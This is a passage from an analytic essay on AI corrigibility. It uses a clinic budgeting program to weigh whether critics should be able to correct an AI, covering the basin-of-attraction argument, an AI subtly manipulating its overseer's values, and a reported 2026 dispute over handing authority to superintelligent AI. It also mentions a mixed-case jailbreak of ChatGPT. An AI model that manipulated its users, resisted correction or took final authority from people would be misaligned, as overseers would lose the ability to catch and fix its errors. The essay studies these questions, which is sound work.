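Some invented figures show how much depends on each premise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the program's value is mistaken, and that a lasting mistake would reduce patients' welfare by 100 units. The critics would notice the mistake half the time, and 80% of their corrections would remove the harm, while the rest would change nothing. Keeping the critics then prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 12 units. If delays and wrongly rejected budgets reduce welfare by 5 units, the critics are worth keeping. If they would notice only one mistake in ten, they prevent an expected loss of 2.4 units, which is less than the harm they cause.

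The board also has to consider that it can still give up its veto next year, but can't get it back after giving it up for good. This is a reason to wait even when an error is fairly unlikely. But waiting can also cause permanent harm, such as the death of a patient whose treatment the board delayed.

The first premise has some support. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, predicts that a trained AI's values will be a mess, because training teaches good behaviour mainly in situations like those it covers. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered if the user typed the question in mixed capital and small letters. Developers can correct such failures as they find them, provided the AI doesn't hide them.

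### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano has argued that value errors would tend to shrink by themselves in a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction. If so, these errors would matter less. He describes a "basin of attraction", a set of starting points that all lead to the same place.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning. An ordinary agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will build successors that share the distortion, whereas a corrigible agent will try to build successors that share the overseer's real preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. So its designers only have to get close enough for this process to start.

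In the clinic, a program that aimed to give patients what they want, but had a poor idea of what quiet patients want, would have a reason to accept a nurse's help in finding out. If the program instead valued ratings for their own sake, it would find nothing to improve.

The number of errors falls only if revision removes them faster than it adds new ones. Suppose a program has 100 mistakes, and each round of revision removes half of them but adds three new ones for every ten it had before. After five rounds, about 33 remain. If each round instead adds six for every ten, the total grows to about 161. One participant in the discussion of the essay is hopeful about an AI that works out values roughly as people do, because broad principles of reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions. He guesses that the basin is wide in some directions and very narrow in others.

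The essay points out that the overseer's values may be distorted too. People may give too much weight to a current ideology, admire moral certainty, or choose advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI and its overseer would then reach good values only if those values also had a broad basin, so that agents starting some way off would still move toward them. But an AI that tried to learn good values directly might then reach them as well, which weakens the reason to prefer a corrigible one. The clinic's board has a similar problem. It has less to fear from the program if people and programs can reach good values even when they start far from them, but if they can't, the critics may never reach those values either.

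*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* doubts that developers could rely on the process even with good overseers. It compares developers to people who build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. They can fix the leaks and drag they find there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Shipbuilders can prepare for this because they can estimate the force of the waves and test each part's strength. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after years of doing research and improving itself. When they train away a bad behaviour, they can't tell whether they have removed its cause. The AI can't help much by examining itself, because it would also have to guess how it will change.

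A defender could reply that every flaw the developers fix still improves the odds. According to the essay, this is true, but the gains should shrink quickly once the visible flaws are gone, and the approach is nearly certain to fail. The essay also notes that someone looking for possible flaws may overestimate the danger. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano himself thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

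The ship comparison also weakens the case for relying on critics, who may miss the same hidden flaws. But if critics can still correct the AI after ten years, they can respond when a flaw finally shows, unless it has already done irreversible damage or the AI can stop them. A board that has made the program's budgets final could see the flaw but not correct it.

### Would a better reasoner need critics?

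People are not very good at moral reflection. Newton and Condorcet were both slow to apply their own principles to slavery. A more capable reasoner with no money at stake might have seen the mistake much sooner.

Some people who work on AI safety already think well of models' values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for an Anthropic audience, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each want after learning more and reflecting further. evhub considers the choice close but would probably favour Claude, while remaining very worried about the alignment of future models.

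The writer Scott Alexander goes further in an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

Alexander's condition assumes that the first premise is false. If people knew that an AI had the right values, those values would contain no errors for critics to find, though Teslo's question about consent would remain. But great ability alone doesn't meet the condition, because more reasoning would only make the ideally coherent Caligula a better torturer.

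An AI may also be much better at some tasks than others. In the discussion below *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggests that AI may have its greatest advantage over people in tasks that give rapid feedback, and he connects this to worries about its competence in moral philosophy. An AI that writes software can run the program to see whether it works, but it has no such test for a moral claim.

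A better moral reasoner could still be very useful without final authority. It could explain its conclusions and let people judge the explanation. If they agreed, it would not need the power to overrule them. This works well as long as their agreement is evidence that the AI is right.

### Critics who share the error

*The limits of corrigibility* shows how easily an adviser could produce agreement. In its example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet to bring the family photo albums so that he can decide how to divide his fortune among his grandnephews. The valet could put flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top and so influence the will without lying. If the billionaire wants to give to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, the valet could shape his values as well as his choice. The essay argues that an AI would have to work out what people truly value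 before it could tell whether it was helping or manipulating them.

Christiano replies that people could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answered "to get you to believe X", they could tell it to stop, and it could escape detection only through elaborate lies. Another participant imagines an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It sincerely thinks its user should value something else and offers to explain why. The user asks many questions, the AI answers them, and the user adopts a mistaken value. If the AI defers to the user's current values, it has no reason to restore the old one. Christiano accepts that values can shift this way. He wants an AI that helps people reflect as they wish to, and he does not expect it to remove the possibility of moral error.

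Critics can therefore start out independent of an AI and end up sharing its mistakes. If the clinic's nurses learn about patient care from the program for ten years, their approval of its budgets will be weak evidence that the budgets are good. A participant in the discussion of the basin essay describes how this could happen to a whole society. People and AI might take a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time and produce a society that people today would find terrible, with nobody left who objects.

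Critics can also share an error with the program from the beginning, because the program learned it from them or from people like them. Suppose the program answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, while a panel of critics answers 800 of them correctly and makes mistakes that are independent of the program's.

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 720 | 180 |
| Program wrong | 80 | 20 |

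If the panel's answer replaced the program's whenever they disagreed, the number of right answers would fall from 900 to 800. A more reliable critic would improve the program's decisions by overruling it, but this panel is less reliable. Its disagreements can still show which answers to check, because its mistakes differ from the program's. If the clinic investigated all 260 disagreements and reached the right answer in 80% of them, it would get 208 of those questions right. Together with the 720 that the program and the panel both got right, that makes 928.

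Now suppose the panel is still right about 800 questions but shares all 100 of the program's mistakes. The two disagree about 100 questions, and the program is right about all of them. The panel is as accurate as before, but it can no longer expose any of the program's mistakes.

So critics don't have to be wiser than an AI to be useful, as long as they make different mistakes and somebody can investigate the disagreements well. Disagreements about values are harder to investigate than disagreements about facts, because the investigators need their own view of what matters, and they may share the program's view. It would help to hear from the man's family and from nurses whom the program did not train.

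### Being heard and being able to reverse a decision

The board could let critics speak to the program without giving them any power over it. Suppose the sister of the man in the coma addresses it before it sets each budget. If its only goal is high ratings, it will use what she says to estimate how many people will complain, then cut the money for his care anyway. Critics who can only speak to the program must rely on its goal to change its decisions, even when that goal is the mistake they are trying to correct. An appeals panel could restore the money without the program's agreement.

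But people who can reverse decisions may reverse good ones. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten complained that safety researchers would be alarmed whatever an AI did. If it resisted attempts to make it evil, they would worry that it might resist people in general, and if it didn't, they would worry that anyone could make it evil. An essay on the blog answers that an AI's values will be flawed at first, so developers need one that lets them fix the flaws. This is a good reason to want an AI that accepts correction, but people could still change an AI with good values for the worse.

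The board could reduce this danger by letting the panel undo decisions but not give the program new goals. A panel of accountants could then block extra money for the man in the coma, but it couldn't order the program to cut the dementia ward's budget. But this favours existing arrangements, and the clinic was already neglecting him. The board could let the panel change the program's goals only with the agreement of people who have different interests, such as nurses, accountants and patients' families. A decision that nobody can undo, such as closing a ward that keeps patients alive, needs approval in advance. None of these rules helps if everyone who has to agree shares the same error.

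### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue about this in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

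This reasoning mainly concerns what is lost by waiting. Supporters compare superintelligence to self-driving cars, which people should use once statistics show that they are safer. That test works for driving because people who disagree about much else agree that fewer crashes are better, and they can count crashes. They have no comparable measure for deciding what a society should aim at.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wants people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Altman had also warned the United Nations Security Council in September that AI might make decisions people no longer understand or control. If people can't understand the decisions, critics are less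 likely to notice an error.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover.

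Applying Amodei's distinction would limit how much damage an error could do, which affects whether waiting is worthwhile. The distinction is useful for drug design, where doctors can test the result. It is harder to apply to the clinic, because a program given the task of dividing a budget also decides whose pain counts. Amodei's other argument, that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security, doesn't depend on any of the four premises. It would count against handing over government even to an AI with no errors in its values.

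Other participants doubt that people will keep the power to correct AI, whatever they want. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes a handover. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry largely accepts one because people think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed alternatives, except for not building superintelligence, are either worse or too unstable to last.
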